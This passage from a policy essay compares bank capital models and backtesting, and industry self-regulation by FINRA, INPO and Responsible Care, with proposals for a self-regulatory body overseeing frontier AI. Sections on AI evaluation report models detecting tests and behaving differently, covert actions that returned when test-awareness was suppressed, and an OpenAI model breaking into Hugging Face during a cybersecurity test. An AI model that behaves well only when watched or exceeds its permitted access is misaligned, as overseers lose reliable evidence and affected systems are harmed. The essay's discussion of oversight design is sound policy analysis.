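Nearly every country with internationally active banks adopted the accord, including many that had no seat on the Committee, partly because a bank that wants to operate abroad needs foreign supervisors to trust its home country's rules. Since 2012 the Committee has also reviewed and reported on how faithfully its members adopt its standards. A body with no power to punish can apparently set rules for most of the world if its members have that power and each worries about being undercut by the others.

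Anyone could check the 1988 calculation, but it treated all companies alike. A loan to the safest manufacturer required as much capital as a loan to a firm near bankruptcy. A bank could therefore sell its safe loans, keep the risky ones that paid more interest, and report the same capital ratio as before.

### How a bank's estimate becomes a requirement

By the 1990s, large banks were using statistical models to track the risk in their trading. A typical model estimated value-at-risk, the loss the bank should exceed only rarely, such as on one day in 100. In January 1996 the Committee amended the accord to let banks use these internal models to calculate their capital requirements, if a supervisor approved. The American version, *Risk-Based Capital Standards* (Federal Register, 1996), required banks with significant trading risk to use their own models.

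The rule required a bank to hold capital of at least three times its own estimate of the loss it should exceed in only one of every 100 ten-day periods. If the estimate was €10 million, the bank needed at least €30 million. The multiplier allowed for long spells of bad markets and for errors in the model. The Committee kept the minimum at three despite an argument, recorded in GlobalCapital's *Market Risk Capital*, that a bank able to prove its model accurate deserved a multiplier of one.

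The 2004 Basel II accord extended the use of internal models to ordinary loans, the largest risk for most banks. The bank sorts its borrowers into grades and estimates how likely those in each grade are to default within a year. Under the advanced version, it also estimates how much of each loan it would lose if the borrower defaulted. The supervisor examines the data and the method before the bank may use the estimates, and checks that the bank also relies on them in its own lending decisions. A formula written by the Committee then converts the estimates into required capital.

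The Committee set the formula at a 99.9% confidence level over one year, so if the estimates and the formula are right, a bank's capital would cover its loan losses in 999 of every 1,000 possible years. That condition matters because borrowers do not default independently, since a recession hurts many of them at once. If a bank expects 1% of its company borrowers to default in an average year, the formula assumes that about 14% will default in the one-in-1,000 bad year.

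The table applies the formula to €100 million of company loans with two and a half years left to run, assuming the bank loses 45% of any amount that defaults.

| Bank's estimate of yearly defaults | Capital required |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | €5.6 million |
| 1% | €7.4 million |
| 1.5% | €8.4 million |
| 2% | €9.2 million |

The 1988 accord required €8 million of capital in every case. Under the 2004 formula, a bank that lowers its estimate of the probability of default from 1% to 0.5% needs €1.8 million less capital, even if its borrowers are no safer.

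Nobody can directly check whether a bank meets the 99.9% standard. By the rule of three over *n*, showing that a bank runs out of capital less than once in 1,000 years would take about 3,000 years without a failure, under unchanging conditions. Weinberg would have called the question trans-scientific. In choosing 99.9%, the Committee's unelected officials decided how much risk to tolerate.

### Testing a model against real losses

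A trading model is easier to check, because each trading day ends with a profit or a loss that the bank can compare with the model's estimate. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of “Backtesting”* (1996) made this comparison compulsory. The Committee took the method from the banks, many of which already used it. Every quarter, the bank looks back over about 250 trading days and counts the exceptions, the days on which it lost more than its model's one-day estimate. If the estimate is meant to cover losses on 99% of days, a correct model should have 2.5 exceptions on average.

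The count varies by luck. If the days are independent, the chance that a correct model has exactly *k* exceptions is

C(250, *k*) × 0.01<sup>*k*</sup> × 0.99<sup>250 − *k*</sup>

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. For zero to four exceptions, the chances are 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%. They add up to 89.2%, so a correct model has five or more exceptions 10.8% of the time.

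A poor model, whose estimates cover only 97% of days, should have 7.5 exceptions on average, but the same calculation with 0.03 in place of 0.01 gives it a 12.8% chance of having four or fewer. If five or more exceptions count as failure, the test fails about one good model in nine and passes about one poor model in eight.

| Days the model really covers | Average exceptions | Chance of 0–4 | Chance of 5–9 | Chance of 10 or more |
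|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

Moving the cut-off does not solve the problem. With a cut-off of seven, the test would fail only 1.4% of correct models but pass 37.5% of the 97% models. If profits and losses follow a bell curve, using a 97% model instead of a 99% model makes the estimate, and the capital that depends on it, about a fifth too low.

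The Committee therefore divided the results into three zones. Up to four exceptions normally have no consequence. With five to nine, the multiplier rises from three to between 3.4 and 3.85, depending on the number of exceptions, unless the bank can show that its model is sound. At ten, the multiplier rises to four almost automatically, and the bank must start improving its model at once. Putting the burden of proof on the bank was a sensible way to use a weak test, because the bank knows most about what caused the exceptions.

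The test has flaws that more data would not fix. Bad days cluster in a crisis, so they are not independent. The basic count is also the same whether a loss is slightly above the estimate or ten times as large, though the Committee told supervisors to take size into account. Still, a poor model has to keep passing. If one year's results did not affect the next, a 97% model would pass two years in a row only 1.6% of the time.

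Loan models don't get this kind of daily test because they forecast losses over a year. But researchers can compare a bank's predicted default rates with its borrowers' actual default rates.

### Did the banks understate their risk?

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, made that comparison using individual German loan records. German banks adopted internal models in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under the new approach with loans still under the old one. The default rates that banks estimated for regulators were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual rates. Loans granted under the models defaulted more often and lost more money than loans under the old approach, yet had lower risk weights. In the example above, a bank that reported a 1% default rate when the true rate was 1.5% would have had €7.4 million of capital instead of €8.4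 million.

The error is hard to explain as bad luck from a financial crisis that surprised everyone. *Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, a related German study, found no such error in the default estimates for loans under the traditional approach, where the estimates did not affect the capital requirement. Behn and colleagues also found that banks charged higher interest on loans granted under the models than on other loans, which suggests that the banks knew about the extra risk. The final version of their study, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2022, reported that banks with more to gain understated risk more. The evidence comes from one country and cannot show what anyone intended.

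In 2013 the Basel Committee asked 32 large banks to estimate the risk of the same borrowers, so that any differences had to come from the banks' methods or their supervisors' rules. For a bank with a typical capital ratio of 10%, the differences could move the reported figure as low as 8% or as high as 12%. The effect was within one percentage point for 22 of the 32 banks. The banks largely agreed about which borrowers were riskier and disagreed mainly about how risky they all were. Two banks reporting the same ratio could therefore be in quite different condition, although the spread doesn't prove that banks understated risk, since some were more cautious than average.

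JPMorgan's trading losses in 2012 show how changing a risk model can hide a problem. That January, its investment office was building up very large bets on corporate debt and exceeded the bank's own value-at-risk limit. At the end of the month, the bank switched the office to a new model, which cut its measured risk from $132 million to $66 million. The traders kept adding to their bets and eventually lost at least $6.2 billion, according to a Senate subcommittee that investigated in 2013. JPMorgan's own inquiry found that staff had run the new model on spreadsheets, copying in data by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably halved the volatility it was measuring. The bank went back to the old model in May.

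A supervisor's approval was not much protection either. In June 2007 the British regulator let the mortgage lender Northern Rock use its own models to calculate how much capital it needed, and a month later the bank announced a 30% rise in its interim dividend because it would need less. In September its customers queued to withdraw their savings. Northern Rock ran out of funding before it suffered large loan losses, so bad estimates did not cause its failure, but the regulator had just agreed to let it hold less capital.

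### The case for models, and a floor under them

Defenders of internal models argue that requiring the same capital against every company, as the simple rules did, gave banks a reason to prefer risky companies and no reason to learn to tell them from safe ones. Internal models changed this to some extent. The study that found the error in German banks' estimates also found that lending by banks with internal models responded more to a borrower's estimated risk.

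Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argues in *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals* (2026) that heavy requirements on low-risk activities have pushed lending to less regulated firms outside the banking system. If she is right, a crude rule can make banks look safer while moving the risk to firms that supervisors watch less closely.

The Basel Committee compromised in 2017. Banks could keep many of their models, but the models could no longer reduce a bank's total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure from the standard calculation, which uses risk weights set by regulators. If the standard calculation gives €100 billion and the bank's own models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. With a capital requirement of 8%, it then needs €5.8 billion of capital instead of €4.8 billion, and a lower estimate from its models would not reduce that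 amount.

The Committee also introduced a leverage ratio, which compares capital with everything the bank owns, without risk weights. On its own, this would be an even blunter rule than the one from 1988. It works better as a second check, because a bank cannot improve its leverage ratio by gaming its risk estimates. The floor also has a drawback, because a bank with very safe loans must hold more capital than those loans need. The Committee decided that this was better than trusting the models completely, and the German evidence supports that decision.

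### American rules in December 2026

The United States already limits banks' use of their own models more strictly than the 2017 floor does. The largest American banks must calculate their capital ratios both with their own models and with the standard weights, and the lower ratio counts. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies proposed replacing these two calculations with one. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would remove internal models for loans and for operational risk, such as fraud and computer failures, but keep them for trading.

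*US Reg Capital Framework*, by Forvis Mazars, lists the agencies' reasons as scarce data, subjective guesses about extreme losses, and large differences between banks that their actual risks did not justify. Anyone who has tried to evaluate a frontier model would recognize these problems.

For trading models, the proposal would replace value-at-risk with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days. Value-at-risk measures how often losses exceed a threshold, but not by how much. The benchmarks that count a slur and a weapon recipe as one failure each have the same weakness.

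Banks would still use some of their own judgment. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, in *Bank Regulatory Capital* (2026), explains that a loan to a company would get a risk weight of 65%, instead of today's 100%, if the bank's internal ratings put the company at investment grade. For a €100 million loan, that would lower the capital requirement from €8 million to €5.2 million. American law forbids regulators from relying on credit rating agencies for this, so the weight would depend on the bank's own rating, subject to checks on its rating system.

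The proposals would take models away from banks, but together with changes to the Federal Reserve's stress tests, they would also cut the largest banks' main capital requirement by 4.8%. A 2023 version would have raised requirements by 16% for the banks it covered, and a 2024 plan by 9% for the very largest, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). All three were meant to apply the same international agreement, but new officials decided that less capital was enough.

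Governor Michael Barr cast the only vote against the proposals at the Federal Reserve. In *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals*, Barr (2026) objects that they drop the international floor for trading risk and use the standard calculation as a cap, so a bank's model could lower its requirement below the standard figure but never raise it above. Barr counts more than 20 significant departures that make the rules weaker than the international standard, and fears that other countries will follow. Bowman replies that the biggest departure, dropping internal models for loans, makes American requirements higher than those abroad, and that the Committee expects countries to adapt its recommendations.

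Both can be right about the parts they mention, but a cap removes the main protection the floor was supposed to provide. The Federal Reserve's board is due to vote on the final rules on 10 December (Gayed, 2026, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*).

### AI developers as their own examiners

AI developers have more freedom than banks had under Basel II. Banks built and ran their own risk models, but officials set the confidence level, wrote the capital formula, approved the models and could penalise a bank whose model failed. An AI developer makes the equivalent decisions itself and can rely on its own tests without anyone's permission.

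AI developers have similar incentives to banks. A lower default estimate lets a bank hold less capital, and a result below a capability threshold can save a developer months of delay or the cost of stronger safeguards. The German study is a reason to expect some evaluations to favor the developer, even if its staff are honest and skilled. In the 2013 comparison, banks ranked borrowers well but disagreed about the overall level of risk. Developers may likewise be more reliable when they say that a new model is more dangerous than the last one than when they say that it is still below the threshold.

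AI evaluations have a further difficulty, which is that an AI model may behave differently when the situation looks like a test. Borrowers do not change their behaviour because a bank is estimating their default rate. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one of each, the best model would rate the evaluation as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing.

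A model that can identify a test when asked does not necessarily behave differently in one. Stronger evidence came in September 2025, when OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research trained models not to take covert actions, such as hiding information from a user. In their tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. But after training, the models' reasoning also included more statements that they were probably in a test, and when the researchers suppressed those statements, covert actions became more common. Some of the improvement may therefore have existed only under test conditions.

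The problem now affects real evaluations. According to Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo examined an early version and found that it mentioned being tested very often. Apollo concluded that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. The International AI Safety Report, published the same month by a government-backed expert panel, also found that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often. An evaluation that a model recognises can still measure what the model can do if it tries its best, but it is much weaker evidence of what the model will do when nobody seems to be checking.

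The largest American banks must hold extra capital that depends partly on their size and connections at the end of the year, so they have a reason to shrink for a few days in December. The Federal Reserve's March proposal would use averages over the whole year instead. The equivalent for AI would be to sample a model's behaviour in ordinary use, where nothing indicates a test, although this raises questions about users' privacy.

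A bank's mistakes in measuring risk are easier to detect and absorb than an AI developer's mistakes about catastrophic risk. JPMorgan's faulty model came to light within months because the bank was losing billions. A trading model with 97% coverage has about a seven in eight chance of showing too many exceptions in its first full year. But if a developer wrongly concludes that its model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, the exception would be an attack. Years without an attack would prove little, because it might be that nobody capable had tried. A bank also has capital to absorb some of its losses, while nothing comparable could absorb the harm from a pandemic.

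Back-testing could still work for failures that are common and limited. Before release, a developer could state how often it expects users to get past its safeguards, and an outside body could check the forecast against a sample of real conversations. If users got past them too much more often than forecast, stronger safeguards would apply automatically, and the developer would have to prove that they were unnecessary. Bad forecasts would be a useful warning, but good forecasts of everyday failures would not show that the developer is right about catastrophic ones, just as 250 ordinary trading days don't show how a bank would fare in a crash.

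A floor may be more valuable, because it works even if nobody can check the developer's estimate. Regulators could require safeguards, such as strong protection against theft, for every model above a certain size, regardless of its evaluation results. California's SB 53 already uses training compute as a crude measure of size, but only to decide which developers it covers. Such a floor would burden the developers of some harmless models, and some developers would design models to fall just below the threshold, much as banks rearranged their loans to suit the 1988 risk weights.

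## Industry bodies that write rules under government supervision

Bank supervisors wrote the capital formula and let banks supply the numbers that go into it. American stockbrokers go further and write most of their own detailed rules, subject to a government agency's approval. In 2026 a Harvard law student, Google and the US Treasury secretary all backed a similar arrangement for frontier AI.

A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members under a government agency's supervision. Most of the AI proposals copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets, supervises FINRA.

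### How brokers regulate each other

In the Lawfare essay *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026), law student Mark Thomas writes that every brokerage firm must join FINRA to trade securities, so a firm cannot avoid a strict rule by resigning. Industry fees pay for FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's.

A minor rule change can take effect as soon as FINRA publishes it. The public then has 60 days to comment, and the SEC can reverse the change. A major change needs public comment and the SEC's approval first, which often takes a few months. FINRA's staff inspect the firms and investigate suspected violations. They can seek fines, repayment to customers, suspension or a permanent ban. A firm that objects can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

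This system offers expertise and speed, and it binds every competitor at once. Its weakness is that the firms pay for and help govern their own inspectors. Congress and the SEC have spent much of the history of American securities regulation trying to correct for that.

### From the shotgun behind the door to FINRA

Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1934 but left stock exchanges to discipline their own members. The Maloney Act of 1938 extended this arrangement to brokers who traded outside the exchanges, and they formed the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, quotes William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, who wanted the exchanges to lead while the government kept its "shotgun, so to speak, behind the door".

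The limits of self-policing were already visible in 1938, when Richard Whitney, a former president of the New York Stock Exchange, went to prison for embezzlement. The SEC found that prominent colleagues had known he was in trouble and had not reported him.

A larger failure came in the late 1960s, when trading grew faster than brokers could process the paperwork. For months the New York exchange closed on Wednesdays so clerks could catch up. More than 100 of its member firms closed or merged, and some had too little capital to repay their customers. The exchange had capital rules but had enforced them leniently. It also fixed the commissions its members charged, which protected brokers from competition at their customers' expense.

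Congress enlarged the SEC's power in 1975, after the original arrangement had lasted 41 years. Exchanges now needed the SEC's approval for most rule changes, and the SEC could add to or delete their rules on its own initiative. It could also review more of their disciplinary decisions and enforce the law directly.

Even the stronger supervisor, the SEC, missed a pricing pattern that two finance professors, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed in 1994. Dealers on Nasdaq, a market the NASD ran, almost never quoted prices of many popular shares in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5 cents. A customer who bought and then sold 1,000 shares paid an extra $125 as a result. In 1996 the SEC concluded that the NASD had failed to police the dealers who dominated it, and required reforms that gave the public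 more seats on its board.

The NASD merged with the New York exchange's enforcement arm in 2007 to form FINRA. Its board now has 10 industry governors and 12 public governors, who cannot have significant business ties to the industry. If two public governors regularly sided with the industry, it would control the board. A year after the merger, Bernard Madoff's enormous fraud collapsed. FINRA and the SEC had both examined his brokerage firm without detecting the fraud, although an outside analyst had been sending the SEC detailed warnings for years.

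Outsiders found the problem in both cases. Christie and Schultz found it using records of dealers' quotes. An AI body that kept its test results private would lose that kind of help.

### Nuclear operators and chemical companies

Two other American industries began to police themselves after disasters, with quite different results.

Nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island. Every utility with a reactor joined, though INPO isn't strictly an SRO because no agency approves its standards. About every two years, a team that includes staff on loan from other utilities spends two weeks at each plant watching the crews work, then grades the plant from 1 to 5. In the 1980s INPO's president began showing the grades to all the utilities' chief executives at a private annual meeting. Joseph Rees, a political scientist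 who studied INPO, thought that fear of embarrassment at the meeting was a powerful motive. The title of his book, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the utilities' belief that another serious accident at any plant could ruin them all.

A bad grade could also raise a utility's insurance premiums. The utilities' jointly owned insurer, which covers damage to their plants, required them to belong to INPO and considered its evaluations when setting rates.

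Even so, peer pressure failed for years at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania whose management INPO repeatedly criticised. In March 1987 the NRC learned that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment, and the company's top two executives left in 1988. INPO had understood the problem well before the NRC acted, but the company responded only after the regulator's order.

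American reactors became much more reliable after 1979. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two a year in the early 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and both changes affected every plant, so there is no comparison group. INPO and the NRC still both missed damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost all the way through part of the reactor's steel lid.

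The chemical industry lost the public's trust in December 1984, when gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1988 the main American trade association launched Responsible Care, a program whose members had to promise to follow its codes on matters such as pollution, accidents and transport. In its first decade, the program did not require outside checks on whether members kept that promise, and the association did not punish companies that ignored the codes.

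Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 plants belonging to 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic releases that plants must report to the government. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was, then compared each plant's total with what they would expect from a plant of its size and type, so that a large refinery would not look worse than a small paint factory merely because of its size.

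The companies that joined polluted more than average for their type of business. King and Lenox found no sign that the programme sped up their progress, and after 1990 members improved more slowly than non-members. The comparison is weaker than an experiment because companies chose whether to join, and it relies on plants' own reports of their releases. But companies that polluted more should have had more easy improvements to make, so these weaknesses don't easily explain their slower progress. A plausible reason is that membership let them share the industry's better reputation without earning it.

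In later work using data from 1988 to 2001, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that members' plants caused about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants, but that membership cut accidents by roughly two thirds. Companies may have followed the codes where it was in their own interest, since an explosion wrecks the company's own plant while pollution mostly harms the neighbours.

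INPO had inspectors, grades that peers could see, financial consequences and a regulator able to shut a plant, while Responsible Care began with none of these. Two cases can't show which condition mattered most, though Peach Bottom is good evidence that having a regulator in the background helps.

Most nuclear utilities in the 1980s were also local monopolies, so one could teach another how to run its pumps safely without losing customers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, compete for the same customers and researchers. If one AI company causes an accident, its rivals may also hope that the public will blame that company and switch to their models.

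### From a law student's essay to a draft order

Thomas published the first essay in April 2026, two months after Anthropic dropped its promise to limit the risk from its own models regardless of what its rivals did. Thomas argued that if membership of a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) were compulsory, a company would not lose ground to its rivals by following the rules, because the rules would bind them all. Nearly all the leading developers already belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that coordinates work on risk. Thomas proposed that a new federal agency recognise the Forum as an SRO.

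Events in June made the companies more interested in a government-supervised industry body. The government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request. Both companies called these steps excessive, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). That month Google published a framework for federal regulation that adopted FINRA's structure. The framework would also cover foreign models and eventually have countries recognise each other's tests.

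On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published an essay calling for a standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. Companies would submit frontier models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. The body's board would include independent technical experts, and its staff would develop tests with government agencies and national laboratories. Submission would be voluntary at first, then required for release in the United States once the process had been shown to work. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised the plan.

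Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator reporting to the SEC. The plan would give Wall Street and AI companies a larger part in setting standards. Claims Journal, which carried the report, said the tests, the funding and the SEC's exact role were still unclear.

Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, filled in many of these gaps on 30 July and changed parts of the April plan. In this version:

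- Every developer with a model trained on at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations would have to join. The supervising agency would set and update the threshold, because existing members would be tempted to draw it in their own favour.
- The agency would grow out of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's existing office for testing AI models.
- Members would elect the industry governors, and independent governors would outnumber them by two or three.
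- A charge on companies that supply computing power would pay for the SRO. It could offer engineers about $1 million a year, far more than a government agency can.
- The agency would approve every rule. It could also demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the SRO's answer was inadequate.

That last power combines two existing ones. Federal energy regulators can order the body that sets reliability rules for the electricity grid to propose a standard, but cannot punish it for a poor response. The SEC can rewrite an SRO's rules. Thomas wants the AI agency to have both powers because a complacent SRO could otherwise write one adequate set of rules and stop there.

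The White House seemed to be moving the same way. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* describes a draft order circulated inside the administration that called for a self-regulatory organization for the developers of the most advanced models. The order stalled in August. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it went further.

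### The companies go ahead alone

Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief of global affairs, wrote on 9 September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI would work with other developers on voluntary standards "with or without government support". Lehane added that these should complement mandatory federal rules, not replace them. Six days later OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*.

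Google, OpenAI and Anthropic tentatively call their body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that they modelled it on FINRA, but without government oversight. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. Nobody has said what it could do to a company that broke its rules.

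The companies use FINRA's name for a body that more closely resembles Responsible Care in its first decade. If outside testers have real access, the authority will have one of INPO's advantages, but it has no insurer that raises premiums after a bad report and no regulator that can stop a model's release. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, are not expected to face the first round of evaluations. 李 also reports that the authority would write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, the power Thomas wanted to keep from the members.

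The Super Intelligence Force, the federal task force overseeing the September accord, has not publicly adopted any of the plans for a self-regulatory organisation (SRO). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the groups the task force promised to consult, including consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. At its October meeting, the task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", according to Stan. Its chairman, Jay Clayton, once ran the SEC, which supervises FINRA. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, predicts that Clayton will quietly let the companies set up an SRO.

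### Who would decide what

The plans differ most in what happens after a model fails.

| Decision | Thomas's July design | Hassabis's plan | Treasury-backed plan | The companies' authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much risk is tolerable | The SRO's board, subject to the agency's approval | Not specified | AI and financial companies would help to decide | The companies' new body |
| What test counts as evidence | SRO staff draft the tests and the agency approves the rules | The body's experts, with government laboratories | Unclear | The companies' new body |
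| Who runs the test | SRO staff | The new body, before release | Unclear | Outside testers, and perhaps the new body |
| What follows from failing | No release; the agency can also fine a company or suspend a model | Nothing binding at first; later, review becomes a condition of release | Unclear | Not specified |

Google's framework would also require models to meet standards before release, but Thomas found that enforcement was the least developed part of all the earlier proposals.

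None of the plans sets a level of tolerable risk. Thomas comes closest to saying who would, and gives the job to a private board. Thomas considers this a strength because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, and a board whose members only the board can remove would be the main protection against sudden political swings. That protection is a good reason to let the board choose tests, but a weaker reason to let it decide how much danger the public must accept. That decision needs a public mandate, and the board would be designed to resist elected officials. Congress could reduce the problem by writing a limit, or at least a ranking of harms, into the law that creates the SRO.

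### Industry money and industry people

One objection is that an industry will control any body it pays for. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare industry funding to the system before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies whose credit ratings misled investors. They also warn of "composition drift", in which public members of a board gradually acquire conflicts of interest.

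Thomas replies that a charge on all computing power would make the SRO less dependent on any single developer. He also argues that rivals would want each other inspected, because each rule burdens some companies more than others, and that capture threatens every kind of regulation, including today's, in which companies lobby officials privately. The argument about rivals is plausible for rules that affect companies differently, but it does not help with rules that burden them all, such as a long delay before release. Rivals can still protect a shared interest, as brokers did when they kept fixed commissions for generations.

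One of Thomas's safeguards could also backfire. A new independent governor would need the support of most industry governors and most independent governors. Thomas expects this to produce governors whom both sides respect, but it also gives the industry governors a veto over the appointment of people meant to restrain the industry.

Nguyen and two colleagues propose a stricter separation. An organisation that takes no money from AI companies would define what "safe" and "tested" mean. The companies could pay for shared testing equipment through an engineering group such as MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks. Model evaluation would be a third function, with its own structure and funding. This plan would protect the judgment about tolerable risk from company money more strongly than it protects the choice of test equipment, which seems the right priority.

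Finding enough neutral funding and experts is difficult. Congress could supply the money, although Thomas prefers an industry charge because congressional funding is unstable. Experts may be harder to find, since Nguyen and colleagues say the skills needed to test frontier models are increasingly concentrated in private companies. A committee that takes no company money could still depend on company staff to explain what a test measures.

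Some critics reject voluntary schemes altogether. Nvidia, Microsoft and dozens of other companies announced another safety alliance after OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face. J.B. Branch responded in Public Citizen's *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can’t Work* that such initiatives are no substitute for government action. Brookings, a research institute, published an argument that governments should accept the standards companies offer but make them enforceable. The chemical industry's experience supports both views, because a promise without sanctions did little to reduce pollution, but a code written by companies may have reduced accidents.

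### Secret findings and foreign models

An SRO for AI would have to keep more secrets than FINRA does. A test showing how a model finds a flaw in a power grid's software would help an attacker, and a body with early access to every frontier model would be an obvious target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues fear that the body could become an informal branch of the intelligence services, or that it could avoid dangerous subjects and leave the country to learn about them from an enemy. In October Nguyen suggested using a laboratory experienced in classified work, such as Sandia National Laboratories, as a link between the SRO and the security agencies.

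This would protect the secrets but would not help the public judge the SRO. INPO faced a similar conflict. Its reports are frank partly because they are confidential, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold some of them from Public Citizen's nuclear campaigners. An AI body could publish grades and overdue repairs while keeping the details of attacks secret. Companies would probably resist because a published grade could move their share price, but that risk would also put some pressure on them to improve.

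Nguyen and colleagues expect officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an American body funded by American companies as the judge of international standards. Nguyen would let allied institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, take part through a forum. Thomas would require foreign developers to follow the rules without giving them a vote, and points out that foreign companies already accept those terms when they list their shares in New York. That comparison holds for access to the American market, but it gives Europeans no reason to adopt the same rules at home.

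Enforcement against foreign models would also be incomplete. Cloud companies could refuse to host an uncertified model, which would stop most business customers from using it, but a determined person could still download it. Thomas would make any American company that deploys an open model responsible for testing it. The agency would keep a register of models that have passed, so that companies need not repeat the tests.

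### How much power a private body may have

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, American courts let Congress give private organisations a part in regulation only if public officials keep the final authority. The Cato Institute thinks the doctrine creates a dilemma for an AI version of FINRA. Loose government supervision may let a private body exercise public power without accountability, while tight supervision brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

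A federal appeals court in Washington applied this limit to FINRA in 2024. FINRA had tried to expel a brokerage firm, Alpine Securities, through a fast procedure that would have removed it before the SEC reviewed the case. The court held in *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA* that this was probably unconstitutional, because expulsion could put the firm out of business before any public official had considered the merits. The ruling was preliminary and did not declare FINRA as a whole unlawful.

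For AI, the hardest case would be an emergency. If testers discovered that a newly released model was helping people attack hospitals, an SRO might want to suspend it within hours. Suspending one product is less drastic than expelling a company from its industry, so *Alpine* may not apply directly, but a developer that depends on one model would cite it. The safest answer is for the SRO to warn the agency and the agency to issue the order. Thomas's April plan let the SRO suspend a model itself, but the July design leaves large fines and suspensions after release to the agency.

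The Cato Institute would also require a federal agency to make or promptly review any decision that punishes a company or blocks a model. It disagrees with Thomas about having a single SRO, arguing that a body that wrote the standards, investigated companies, judged disputes and imposed penalties would attract ever closer federal control, as the securities bodies did. Cato proposes several specialised bodies instead, each under an agency that already has expertise in its field. A body for cyber risks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. Within each field, private evaluators could compete to develop better tests. CAISI would decide which models count as frontier and set a minimum standard for all evaluators.

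Specialists would probably write better biology tests than generalists. Cato admits that companies might shop for the most lenient evaluator, and relies on the federal minimum to prevent this. That minimum would have to be demanding, because evaluators would have a reason to please the companies that chose them, as competing credit rating agencies did.

Dividing the work by subject also suits some dangers better than others. When OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, a cyber body could have investigated. But a model that exceeds the limits its developers set could also cause damage in a biology laboratory or a bank, and no existing agency specialises in such models. Under Cato's plan the problem would probably fall to CAISI, which would then need much of the staff and authority that Thomas wants to give a single supervisor.

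## Government institutes and standards committees that write AI standards

Several plans for an industry body would build on CAISI, the office that already tests AI models for the American government. Britain has a similar institute. Both can measure what a model does, but neither can forbid its release. The European Union instead passed a binding law and left much of its technical detail to committees of private standards bodies.

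### Institutes that test models

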